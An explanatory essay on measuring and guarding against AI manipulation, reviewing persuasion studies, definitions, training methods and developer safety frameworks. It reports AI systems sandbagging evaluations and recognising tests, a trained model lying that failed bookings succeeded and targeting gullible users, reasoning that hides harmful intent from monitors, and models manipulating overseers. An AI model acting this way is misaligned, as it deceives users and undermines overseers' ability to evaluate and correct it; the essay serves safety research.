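The simplest reason a capable persuader can score low is that it refuses. A model that declines to write a guilt trip scores zero for guilt trips, however good it would have been at them. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among recent models, GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people of extreme things, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did. This is strong evidence of how willing each model is, but it doesn't show which is the better persuader. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest testing a version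 of the model that has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Evaluators can also use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Usually only the developer has the version that doesn't refuse, so an outside evaluator who has to rely on jailbreaks can't easily tell whether a poor result is due to the model or the jailbreak.

Weak prompting has a similar effect. In the political experiments, the same models were more persuasive when told to offer facts and evidence than when told to be as persuasive as they could, which is the obvious instruction to use in a test. An evaluator can never be sure of having found the best prompt, and someone who spends a month trying to misuse the model may find a better one.

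Post-training can widen the gap further, since it raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% in the same experiments, and anyone with the weights can do more of it. This is why Clymer and colleagues want a model to fail *after* fine-tuning. The method they trust most is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of people doing the task successfully. If it still fails, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least by the strategies in the examples. They consider a failure after reinforcement learning less informative. (One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from.)

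Good examples of persuasion are hard to choose. Transcripts from professional canvassers would train the model to persuade like a canvasser, but canvassers did worse than AI in the expert study. Transcripts from a stronger AI might be better. Either way, an evaluator who does the fine-tuning properly may end up with a model that is skilled at manipulation on the company's servers, and will have to keep it from leaking. If the fine-tuning succeeds, the inability argument fails, even if the released version of the adviser is bad at manipulation. Fine-tuning will probably succeed on a model whose skills a developer has tried to remove by unlearning, given how quickly other abilities have come back.

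Most tests are also short. A fifteen-minute conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot is poor evidence of how a model would affect a man who talks to it every evening for three months, tells it about his marriage and comes to rely on its advice. We don't know whether he would become easier to manipulate. He might trust the model more, or he might learn its habits and stop paying attention. An inability argument needs evidence about prolonged use, because a short conversation may not be the worst case.

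Ethical rules create another gap, because researchers can't let a model lie to people about things that matter to them, as a real manipulator would. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, gives an example. OpenAI had GPT-4o write arguments like those on the ChangeMyView forum and paid contractors to rate them. The ratings put them at about the 78th percentile of the human comparison group. Researchers in Zurich then ran GPT-4o on the forum itself without telling its users, and the accounts changed people's minds at a rate that would have put them at about the 98th percentile. The accounts also lied freely, with one claiming to be a victim of rape and another a counsellor who specialised in abuse.

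These percentiles aren't directly comparable, because one is based on contractors' ratings of the arguments and the other on whether the forum's own users changed their minds. The jump from 78 to 98 therefore doesn't measure how much difference lying made. Linch calls the Zurich experiment unethical but says that also made it more realistic, since people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion won't follow research ethics either.

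Testing on simulated people would avoid the ethical problem and most of the cost, but *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* rejects language models as stand-ins, calling them unrealistic and unable to reliably model what people believe. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the two groups behaved differently in conversation.

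Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Dassanayake and colleagues cite evidence that some leading models can tell when they are being tested, and that some have sandbagged. Evaluators can vary the setting and the signs of monitoring, then look for sudden improvements. They can also add random noise to the model's weights. Noise should gradually make a weak model worse, so if performance improves at first, the noise may have disrupted sandbagging and exposed a hidden ability. Dassanayake and colleagues don't think any of these checks gives complete assurance. They also point out that fooling evaluators about one's abilities is itself a form of manipulation, so a test of manipulation is least reliable for the models that are best at manipulating.

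All these problems make a model look weaker than it is. A test can therefore show that a model is a strong persuader, but a weak result may only mean that the evaluators didn't try hard enough.

### What Google DeepMind found when it tested Gemini

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, which are among the most thorough attempts to measure manipulation directly. The experiments had 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

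Every participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave an opinion again. About a third learned from cards they turned over on the screen. The rest talked with Gemini for at least five exchanges. For half of them, the model had instructions to use manipulative cues (explicit steering), and for the other half it had only a covert goal (non-explicit steering). The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds beyond reading one-sided material.

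The researchers measured efficacy in four ways. They counted how many people moved further in the direction they already leaned, and how many crossed the midpoint to the model's side. The other two measures were actions, one of which involved real money. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see a financial adviser or stake a real bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two food supplements, and could then consult a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

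The model was most effective in finance, less so in policy and least in health:

| Domain | Compared with cards | Explicit compared with non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI conditions did better on both belief measures and on petitions, with no clear difference in donations | No clear difference on any measure |
| Finance | Both AI conditions did better on both belief measures and on staking money | Explicit steering did better at strengthening beliefs only |
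| Health | Explicit steering changed more people's sides; non-explicit steering strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did | Explicit steering did better at changing sides |

Gemini's low score on health may reflect its safety training rather than an inability to persuade people on medical matters. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this training may have made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions, and participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. If so, a user who got around the training might see a different result. The model also faced a stronger comparison in health, where the cards were unusually effective, perhaps because they quoted reviews from fictitious focus groups.

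The researchers used another language model to detect manipulative cues in Gemini's replies. They did this only for the policy conversations, because that was where they had checked the model against human annotators. With explicit steering, 30.3% of replies contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% with non-explicit steering. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups.

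How often a model used manipulative cues did not reliably predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behavior. In the policy experiments, explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative cues but made no clear difference to what participants believed or did. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The model may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting, in which case those appeals didn't cause the failure to persuade.

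So the adviser's developer can't count manipulative replies to find out whether the adviser is a weak persuader. The developer would have to measure the adviser's effect on people.

The developer would also have to measure the model's persuasiveness more than once. Results in one domain did not predict results in the others well, and each of the four efficacy measures differed between countries in every domain. India differed from the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the US and the UK showed no clear difference. A test of the adviser on British volunteers would therefore be poor evidence of how it would affect smokers in India. Applying the standard of 4,603 people to one task in each of the nine combinations of domain and country would take 41,427 participants, about four times as many as DeepMind recruited, not counting control groups.

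### Do laboratory results exaggerate the danger?

Some writers think the experiments instead overstate how persuasive a model is. In a laboratory, researchers pay people to read what an AI writes to them without distractions, but outside it, most people ignore most attempts to persuade them.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that conversations with AI are persuasive, more so than static messages by 41% to 52% in the political experiments. But he thinks persuading people is the easy part, and that getting their attention or changing a settled view is harder. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter by AI costs $48 to $75 once the cost of reaching people is counted, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half matters to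 a campaign manager, but it doesn't suggest that voters can't resist AI.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now. He finds no evidence of them, and he says that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world. In the essay's subtitle on his own blog, he gives much the same reason as Simon, that AIs can win a debate but can't make anyone listen.

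Linch is more tentative. His best guess is that current AI is somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, even though it beats professionals in experiments. He trusts his impression of the real world more than the experiments, which he considers contrived. In the donation experiment, for example, people were deciding what to do with fractions of a pound, and they might be harder to persuade if the sum were large. But he also counts much more than text conversation as persuasion, including building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies. A system could easily beat every canvasser in a text conversation and be mediocre at the rest, so he and the experimenters partly disagree about what to measure.

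The sceptics are probably right about mass campaigns for now. Even the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose researchers helped run the political experiments, describes the real-world impact as uncertain. But their argument is much weaker for a chatbot that people already consult, because the user starts the conversation and the chatbot doesn't have to win anyone's attention. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that American candidates now track what chatbots tell voters about them. One candidate for a transit board in the Denver area found that chatbots didn't recognise his race as a real election. He created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site, so that voters who asked a chatbot would at least find out that the race existed.

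These voters are asking for information, and nothing in the report suggests that the chatbots are trying to sway them. But the candidates' efforts show that chatbots already have these voters' attention. David Rand, who worked on the election experiments, told Marketplace that conversations of about six minutes had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political advertisement. Whoever controls a popular chatbot could have such conversations without paying to reach people, and so could the chatbot itself if training had given it an aim of its own.

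*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* takes this further with a scenario in which an AI supplies much of what people read. A lie would look as helpful and authoritative as everything else the AI writes, and six other sources would seem to confirm it because they all trace back to the same AI. The essay argues that most people could then come to believe something slightly crazy, such as that a trusted adviser was secretly working against them, though not that 1 + 1 = 3. This is speculation about a future system without safeguards, but it describes a condition under which Simon's bottleneck would disappear.

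Tadepalli's evidence is hard to interpret because AI persuasion might not be visible for several reasons. Current models might be weaker than the experiments suggest. Campaigns might not have used them much, or the models might have refused to help. Or the persuasion might have happened without anyone noticing, as the Zurich researchers intended on ChangeMyView. Only the first explanation would support an inability argument. A developer couldn't cite quiet recent elections as proof that its adviser can't manipulate a smoker, because the difficulty of getting people to talk to a model doesn't protect a smoker who started the conversation himself.

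## What would a guarantee against manipulation have to specify?

A developer who can't show that the health adviser is unable to manipulate people can still try to guarantee that it won't, but the guarantee has to define manipulation. "Influence that bypasses someone's capacity to reason" is clear enough for a clinician reading a transcript, but too loose to train on or to prove anything about. The guarantee needs a condition that people can check, and every obvious candidate either allows some manipulation or forbids some honest help.

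### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) found four ideas recurring in earlier definitions of manipulation. They focused on manipulation that designers did not intend, and concluded that there was not yet an agreed definition of manipulation or a reliable way to measure it.

A system has an *incentive* to change someone's beliefs if doing so would raise its reward in training. A developer can look for incentives without reading any conversations by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. If the arrows lead from the system's action through the user's beliefs to its reward, the system has an incentive to change those beliefs. But a model can learn to guilt-trip people from novels in pretraining, without anyone rewarding it for influence. And software that chooses the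 order of a pupil's maths exercises has an incentive to change what the pupil believes, which it needs in order to be useful.

Under the definition Carroll and colleagues adopt, a system has *intent* if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One possible test is to change what works and see whether the behaviour changes too. A tester could tell the adviser that this smoker becomes more stubborn whenever anyone mentions his family. The pressure looks planned if the adviser stops mentioning his daughter and finds another way to press him, and habitual if it mentions her anyway. But habitual pressure may hurt him as much as planned pressure would, so a rule against intent alone would miss it, and would also forbid a tutor from planning how to correct a child's mistake.

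*Covertness* is how unaware a person is of the way the system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask people whether they noticed the attempt, but people are often wrong about how a system works, and the question itself may prompt some of them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. The tutor who set 71 − 46 to test a suspicion about the child's subtraction didn't explain why, and nobody would call that manipulation. A guilt trip, though, can happen in plain view. Carroll and colleagues would say that someone who notices the influence and doesn't assent to it is facing coercion. But under the definition they cite, coercion leaves a person only one acceptable choice, and the smoker can still close the window.

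*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* counts influence as manipulation only when the system's objective is hidden. That definition would cover an adviser that secretly works for a cigarette company, but not the clinic's adviser when it invents a midnight deadline, because the smoker knows that the clinic wants him to quit.

*Harm* is the criterion people care about most. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. To measure this, researchers have to decide whether "without it" means no adviser, a leaflet or a different adviser. They can't just use people's starting beliefs as the baseline, because beliefs change anyway, often for the better. Even with a good comparison, harm alone is the wrong test. The line about the daughter is still manipulation if it makes the man quit, and an honest account of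 a drug's side effects isn't manipulation even if it leads him to keep smoking.

Truthfulness wouldn't be enough either, since an adviser can manipulate someone with carefully selected facts. Carroll and colleagues mention a harder case, graphic smoking warnings. These may tell people nothing new and work largely through fear, yet they don't clearly seem manipulative. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether the adviser may show the man such a picture.

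Combining the criteria would remove some of these counterexamples, but each criterion requires different evidence. To establish intent, a developer has to understand what goes on inside the model. Covertness depends on what the user knows, and harm depends on what happens to them afterwards. Incentives are the easiest of the four to design for, because they depend mostly on the training set-up, which the developer controls.

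### Training that gives no credit for a changed mind

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what a system should aim for there and if deliberate influence could easily do damage. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few people would want a company to write down the correct beliefs and reward a system for producing them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore try to leave the system with no incentive to influence the delicate part at all.

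Suppose the smoker rates the adviser's replies out of ten and the developer trains the adviser on those ratings. A reply can affect the rating directly, because he likes or dislikes it. It can also affect the rating indirectly, by changing what he believes about himself, about quitting or about the adviser. A *path-specific objective* counts only the effect along the direct path.

Let $R(a, B)$ be the rating that reply $a$ gets from a man with beliefs $B$, and let $B_a$ be the beliefs he has after reading it. Ordinary training looks for the reply with the highest $R(a, B_a)$. The path-specific objective replaces his actual beliefs with the ones he would have had after some default reply $\bar{a}$:

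$$\text{score}(a) = R(a, B_{\bar{a}})$$

Suppose the default reply leaves his beliefs unchanged. The adviser could honestly advise him to ask the clinic about varenicline, which he would rate 6 whether or not it changed his mind. Or it could pressure him with flattery, telling him that he is too perceptive to need a clinic and that only the adviser really understands him. He would rate this 9 if he came to believe it, but only 5 if he didn't, because he would find it slimy. When the pressure works, ordinary training favors it because it gets a 9 rather than a 6. The path-specific objective uses the rating he would give with his beliefs unchanged, so it scores the pressure 5 and favors the honest advice.

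A third possible reply explains why two failed attempts to quit by willpower are almost no evidence of whether he can quit. Before he understands the explanation, it seems pedantic and he rates it 5. Once he understands it, he is relieved and rates it 8.

| Reply | Beliefs unchanged | Beliefs changed | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Flattering pressure | 5 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
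| Good explanation | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The path-specific objective gives the explanation the same low score as the pressure. It penalises teaching because the value of teaching comes from changing what someone believes.

No choice of default reply would give the adviser a reason to explain things well, because the method works by ignoring whatever the reply does to the man's beliefs. If the default were a clear leaflet on the same subject, the calculation would treat the man as having already understood the point, and the explanation would score 8. But the adviser would get that score whether or not its own explanation had helped him to understand.

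Another possibility is to count only some beliefs as delicate. The adviser could earn credit for changing the smoker's beliefs about varenicline but not his beliefs about himself. But the belief that the explanation corrects, "I'm unable to quit," is a belief about himself. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision. For an adviser, that choice requires the developer to draw the line between explaining and manipulating again. A use constraint therefore has its own entanglement problem. It is hard to remove the reward for manipulating without also removing the reward for explaining, just as it is hard for a capability limit to remove one skill without the other.

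Clinicians can grade each reply before the smoker sees it, which is a rough version of the same idea because it also keeps his changed beliefs out of the score. They can partly make up for leaving those beliefs out by giving good marks to explanations they expect people to understand. The specification is then whatever standard the clinicians have in mind.

### What removing the incentive doesn't do

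Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on two small simulations. In one, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent takes the long way round for a reward of 1. But if the person has already ended up in the river by accident, it takes the short path.

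The researchers consider this sensible because the agent adapts to events without causing them. It is less reassuring in an adviser, because the method removes the incentive to make the smoker lonely or dependent but not the incentive to exploit him if he is already lonely. If he believed before the conversation that only the adviser understands him, he might rate the flattering pressure a 9 without any change in his beliefs, and the path-specific objective would count the full rating.

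In the other simulation, a system recommended articles to ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in their preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is what Farquhar and colleagues call *stable*, meaning that influence the system has no incentive to exert rarely does harm. They regard stability as a serious requirement and say it seems hard to prove. They suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable, because those already withstand pressure from many directions. It would be harder to argue that a man's confidence is stable in his third week without cigarettes.

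The score is also hard to calculate in practice, because it depends on how a man whose mind the reply hadn't changed would rate that same reply, and nobody can observe this when the reply does change his mind. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify these quantities without further assumptions, except for effects within a single step. A simulation can supply them, so the developer would need a simulated smoker who reacts like a real one.

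### A model that learned whom to manipulate

In the invented example, ordinary training rewards using flattering pressure on everyone only if it works often enough. If it works on 2 people in 100, this approach scores an average of 5.08, below the 6 for honest advice. But an adviser that can recognise those two people can pressure only them and be honest with the other 98. Its average is then 6.06, only slightly higher than 6 but still the highest score available.

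Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training can discover this strategy. They took a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion weights and had it talk with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations with the result, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. The conversations began from about 128,000 different starting points in four settings:

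- In *therapy-talk*, users described an urge such as taking drugs or stealing, and liked replies that encouraged it.
- In *booking-assistance*, the model's attempt to book a ticket failed, and the user couldn't see the failure.
- In *action-advice*, users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as trying smoking, and gave better ratings later if they did it and enjoyed it.
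- In *political-questions*, users liked replies that agreed with them.

Before this training, the model behaved well in almost every setting. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use, lying that bookings had gone through and agreeing with extreme political views. When users asked for advice about something they were considering doing, it left out the bad consequences, which made them much more likely to go ahead.

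The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy-talk users susceptible and had the rest respond well to sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to advise everyone else properly. The susceptible users were easy to spot because their profiles contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the profiles differed in some other way instead. A random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of the susceptible ones. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

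Two remedies helped less than Williams and colleagues had expected. Adding ordinary safety data, even up to 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The other remedy was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and removed the harmful ones from the training data. This often reduced the harm, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking-assistance task, the veto stopped the model from learning to lie about the booking, but the model learned instead to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

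The veto ruled out one way of getting a thumbs up after a failed booking, but training produced another that the veto model didn't flag as harmful. If a specification lists forbidden tactics but leaves the reward for influence in place, training will tend to produce tactics that the list omits.

A path-specific objective should work well against the lie about the booking, because the model gets its thumbs up by making the user falsely believe he has a ticket. It would help much less in therapy-talk, where the users wanted encouragement from the start and the model didn't have to change their beliefs to please them.

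The experiment also shows why intent is hard to establish. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. A monitor checking that reasoning for bad intent would therefore mostly find concern for the user. Williams and colleagues compare these justifications to motivated reasoning in people and warn that they may not reflect how the model produces its replies.

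All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that the action-advice set-up is unrealistic. They cite the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence of similar effects with real people, but Chandna and colleagues later found major bugs in that study. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion weights. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial training does. It does support having clinicians grade the replies, since a model usually has no information about its grader and so can't tailor its tactics to that person's weaknesses.

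### What a proof would need

If an adviser behaves well with 98 people in 100, tests can easily miss how it treats the other two, which is a good reason to want more than test results. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone can't justify high confidence in powerful systems, noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months and users still got around its safeguards within a day. The paper proposes guarantees built from three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

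A developer needs a world model unless the specification concerns only inputs and outputs. The program that deletes from a reply every date and time missing from the clinic's booking system meets a specification of this kind, because checking it requires only the text of the reply and the bookings. Manipulation concerns how a reply affects the reader, so a proof about manipulation needs a model of the reader.

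Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. To prove that it never will, the developer would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person receiving it. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably extract beliefs from such a system. "Harm" is also vague enough that people disagree about borderline cases. "Manipulation" has the same problems. A guarantee could instead ban something measurable, such as particular phrases, but these may track manipulation well only until a system starts optimising against the ban.

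They rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. A rule in ordinary language that another AI system interprets, such as "don't manipulate the user", is at level 2. One of their examples is a system that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments. Its world model covers the human body and environmental factors, which might be enough to verify a diagnosis. But the model doesn't cover how the patient thinks, so it couldn't be used to check whether the system's wording had frightened him into agreeing to a treatment.

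The main objection is that nobody has a usable model of how people change their minds. Dalrymple and colleagues largely accept this. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable to people, and note that such a model would itself amount to an AGI. They still have several replies to the objection.

One approach is to model people loosely. The world model lists ways a person might react, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for all of them. This works when the list is short. A self-driving car can allow for a pedestrian stepping out in any direction, because it can slow down. But a smoker might react to almost any sentence in almost any way, including giving up in despair after hearing an accurate statistic. If the list includes every such reaction, hardly any useful reply will pass.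 If the developer removes the unlikely ones, the proof depends on knowing which reactions are unlikely, and nobody knows that.

Another answer is to include the world model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a proof based on it holds in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With a 1% chance of error per reply, the guaranteed probability is about 82% for a conversation of 20 replies and practically zero for 90 such conversations over three months.

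They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This seems reasonable for a plan to seize a power station, but the argument is weaker for manipulation, which doesn't need to be reliable or complicated. The lie about the clinic's last free place does damage even if it works on only one smoker in five, and telling it doesn't require an accurate model of any of them.

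Their last reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and this is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but a regulator who reads "smokers react to this sentence in one of the following ways" still has no way to check whether it is true.

Even if someone built the missing model, the resulting verifier would itself be a risk. It would contain the most detailed model of people ever built, and Kumar and Garrabrant considered that kind of system only a small error away from manipulation. A strong guarantee of this kind would thus depend on the knowledge that a capability limit is meant to remove.

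Dalrymple and colleagues expect some guarantees to be possible much sooner, such as a proof that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. For the adviser, engineers might prove similar things about the software around the model, such as that no reply reaches the smoker without passing a check, or that one patient's records never enter another's conversation. These proofs would be useful, but they wouldn't show that the adviser's replies are free of manipulation.

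### Knowledge of people without a goal

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has proposed a design that does not require defining manipulation for the model itself. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. Their "Scientist AI" would have intelligence but very little ability to act and no goals. Given a question and a possible answer, it would return the probability that the answer is true. Bengio and colleagues say it could model people, since a scientist can study agents without imitating them.

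The smoker's clinic could ask the AI how likely he is to quit with varenicline, or how he would react to a mention of his daughter. The AI should answer both questions accurately but have no stake in whether he quits. To achieve this, the developers would train it to distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X is true", so that it explains what people write without adopting their aims. They could also ask it for predictions about an imagined world in which its answers have no effect, so that it couldn't, for example, sway an election by forecasting the result.

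Bengio went on to lead research at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is developing the idea. The idea's central claim, according to *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world turns out. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the crucial property *consequence invariance*. Training rewards the system for how well its hypotheses explain the data, and never for what happens after it gives an answer. This is the strictest form of the incentive criterion, because it blocks every path from the answer through the world back to the reward, and not only the path through the user's beliefs that Farquhar and colleagues block.

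A team led by Bengio argues in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that a predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating that harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among the networks that training might start from, and nothing in training directly favours them. Given assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare dangerous predictors are, the team proves that, with a separate guardrail in place, training has only a small chance of producing a predictor that does more than a set amount of harm. The proof improves on a general hope that the system will be honest, but its conclusion depends on those assumptions, and a theorem can't establish that a real network satisfies them.

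The guardrail has to withhold answers that are too likely to cause harm, so someone still has to specify what harm includes. They would have to decide, for example, whether a guilt trip that saves a man's life counts as harm.

Accuracy alone can't always determine what the system should answer, either. Suppose the smoker will get discouraged and have a 10% chance of quitting if the system tells him 10%, but will try harder and have a 30% chance if it tells him 30%. Either prediction would be accurate once he heard it, and choosing between them influences him. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) examines such problems and notes that the LawZero design gives the predictor a single correct answer by treating the published prediction as something imposed from outside, and leaves any choice between self-fulfilling predictions to the *scaffold*, the separate software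 that decides what people see. The scaffold is supposed to follow criteria written in advance that others can audit.

None of this prevents misuse. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal and telling it what happened after each step. Manipulating the smoker would take less work. A cigarette company could write twelve replies, ask how likely each is to keep him smoking, and send the best one. This is the same method as the reply selector in the political experiments, but with a better predictor, and the predictor's honesty would make it more effective. Bengio and colleagues say that technical guardrails, security and law would have to deal with such cases. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

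Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio about the project, reports that critics doubt the approach would be so technically sound in practice. They also think it may arrive too late to matter, because the leading models are advancing fast and are expensive to match. Bengio now believes that the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. That would answer the objection that customers want agents, but the agent's goals would have to come from the scaffold.

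An adviser would depend heavily on its scaffold too. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, accepts that such a predictor may withhold what it knows but argues that it won't lie. A predictor with no goals has no reason to withhold things selectively. But a smoker who has just said he can't quit needs more than a list of probabilities. In this design, the scaffold has to decide which true facts to tell him, in what order and in how much detail, and to do that well it has to consider what he will come to believe. The proof about the predictor doesn't cover those decisions.

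## Which strategy have developers and lawmakers chosen, and does it hold?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all leave their models' persuasive ability in place and try to control its use. They rely mainly on written rules, safety training, monitoring and tests, which are much looser methods than mathematical proof. European law also regulates what a system does to people, not how persuasive it could be. Tests suggest that these constraints can work well against direct requests, but their effectiveness varies a lot between models, and a little fine-tuning can remove them.

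### Google's threshold for manipulation

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, September 2025) announced that Google DeepMind would add harmful manipulation to the severe risks it tests for. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) sets a *critical capability level* for each kind of risk, the level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm if nobody took precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if, in its conversations with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google calls this level exploratory and doesn't list the high-stakes contexts.

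If a model is below all the thresholds, Google accepts it for further development and release because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to severe harm. This is an inability argument, so it fails if the tests underestimate the model. Google tries to allow for that by testing models with extra software and computing power, and by setting an alert threshold slightly below the critical level. But it acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing them.

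Google can still release a model above the manipulation threshold, but first it has to add safeguards, such as safety training, monitoring, account moderation and user verification, and make a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also has to protect the weights. Google recommends "Security level 2+", which starts from the second level of a scale by RAND, a research organisation, and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It recommends the same level for models that could help with weapons or cyber attacks, and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Google argues that manipulation does harm more slowly than some other threats and that society can defend itself, so stricter security wouldn't be worth the harm to innovation.

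None of the safeguards Google lists would make the model less able to manipulate people. Protecting the weights therefore matters a great deal, because anyone who obtains them may be able to train away the other safeguards. Yet Google allows itself to publish the weights of a model above the threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. After that, no limits on use would bind anyone who downloaded the model.

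Google also considers the extra risk from releasing its own model to be low if another public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. This makes sense for a single release, because a cigarette company that Google turned away could use the other model. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. Google itself says its security recommendations will work only if the whole field adopts them.

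The framework also leaves out manipulation that causes significant but not severe harm. Google introduced lower thresholds for this level of harm in April 2026, but not for manipulation. An AI adviser that talked a few hundred smokers out of quitting might therefore never trigger the framework's procedures, though Google has other safety practices for less extreme risks.

The other omission is the risk that a model manipulates Google's own staff. Google treats manipulation as misuse, and it requires the safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model to outsiders. Dassanayake and colleagues worried about a model that manipulates the employees who oversee it, which could happen before any release. Google's separate threshold for stealth and situational awareness covers some of this risk, including during internal use. But that threshold is about whether a model can understand its surroundings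 and get around basic oversight, and a model could become good at persuading people before it was good at either.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI once had a stricter policy. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which set out its procedures for severe risks, OpenAI graded models on persuasion from "low" to "critical", as it did for cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. A model rated critical could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI committed to stop developing any model that was still rated critical after safeguards. That is probably the closest a leading developer has come to promising a limit on persuasive capability, although safeguards could have lowered a model's grade without making it any less able to persuade.

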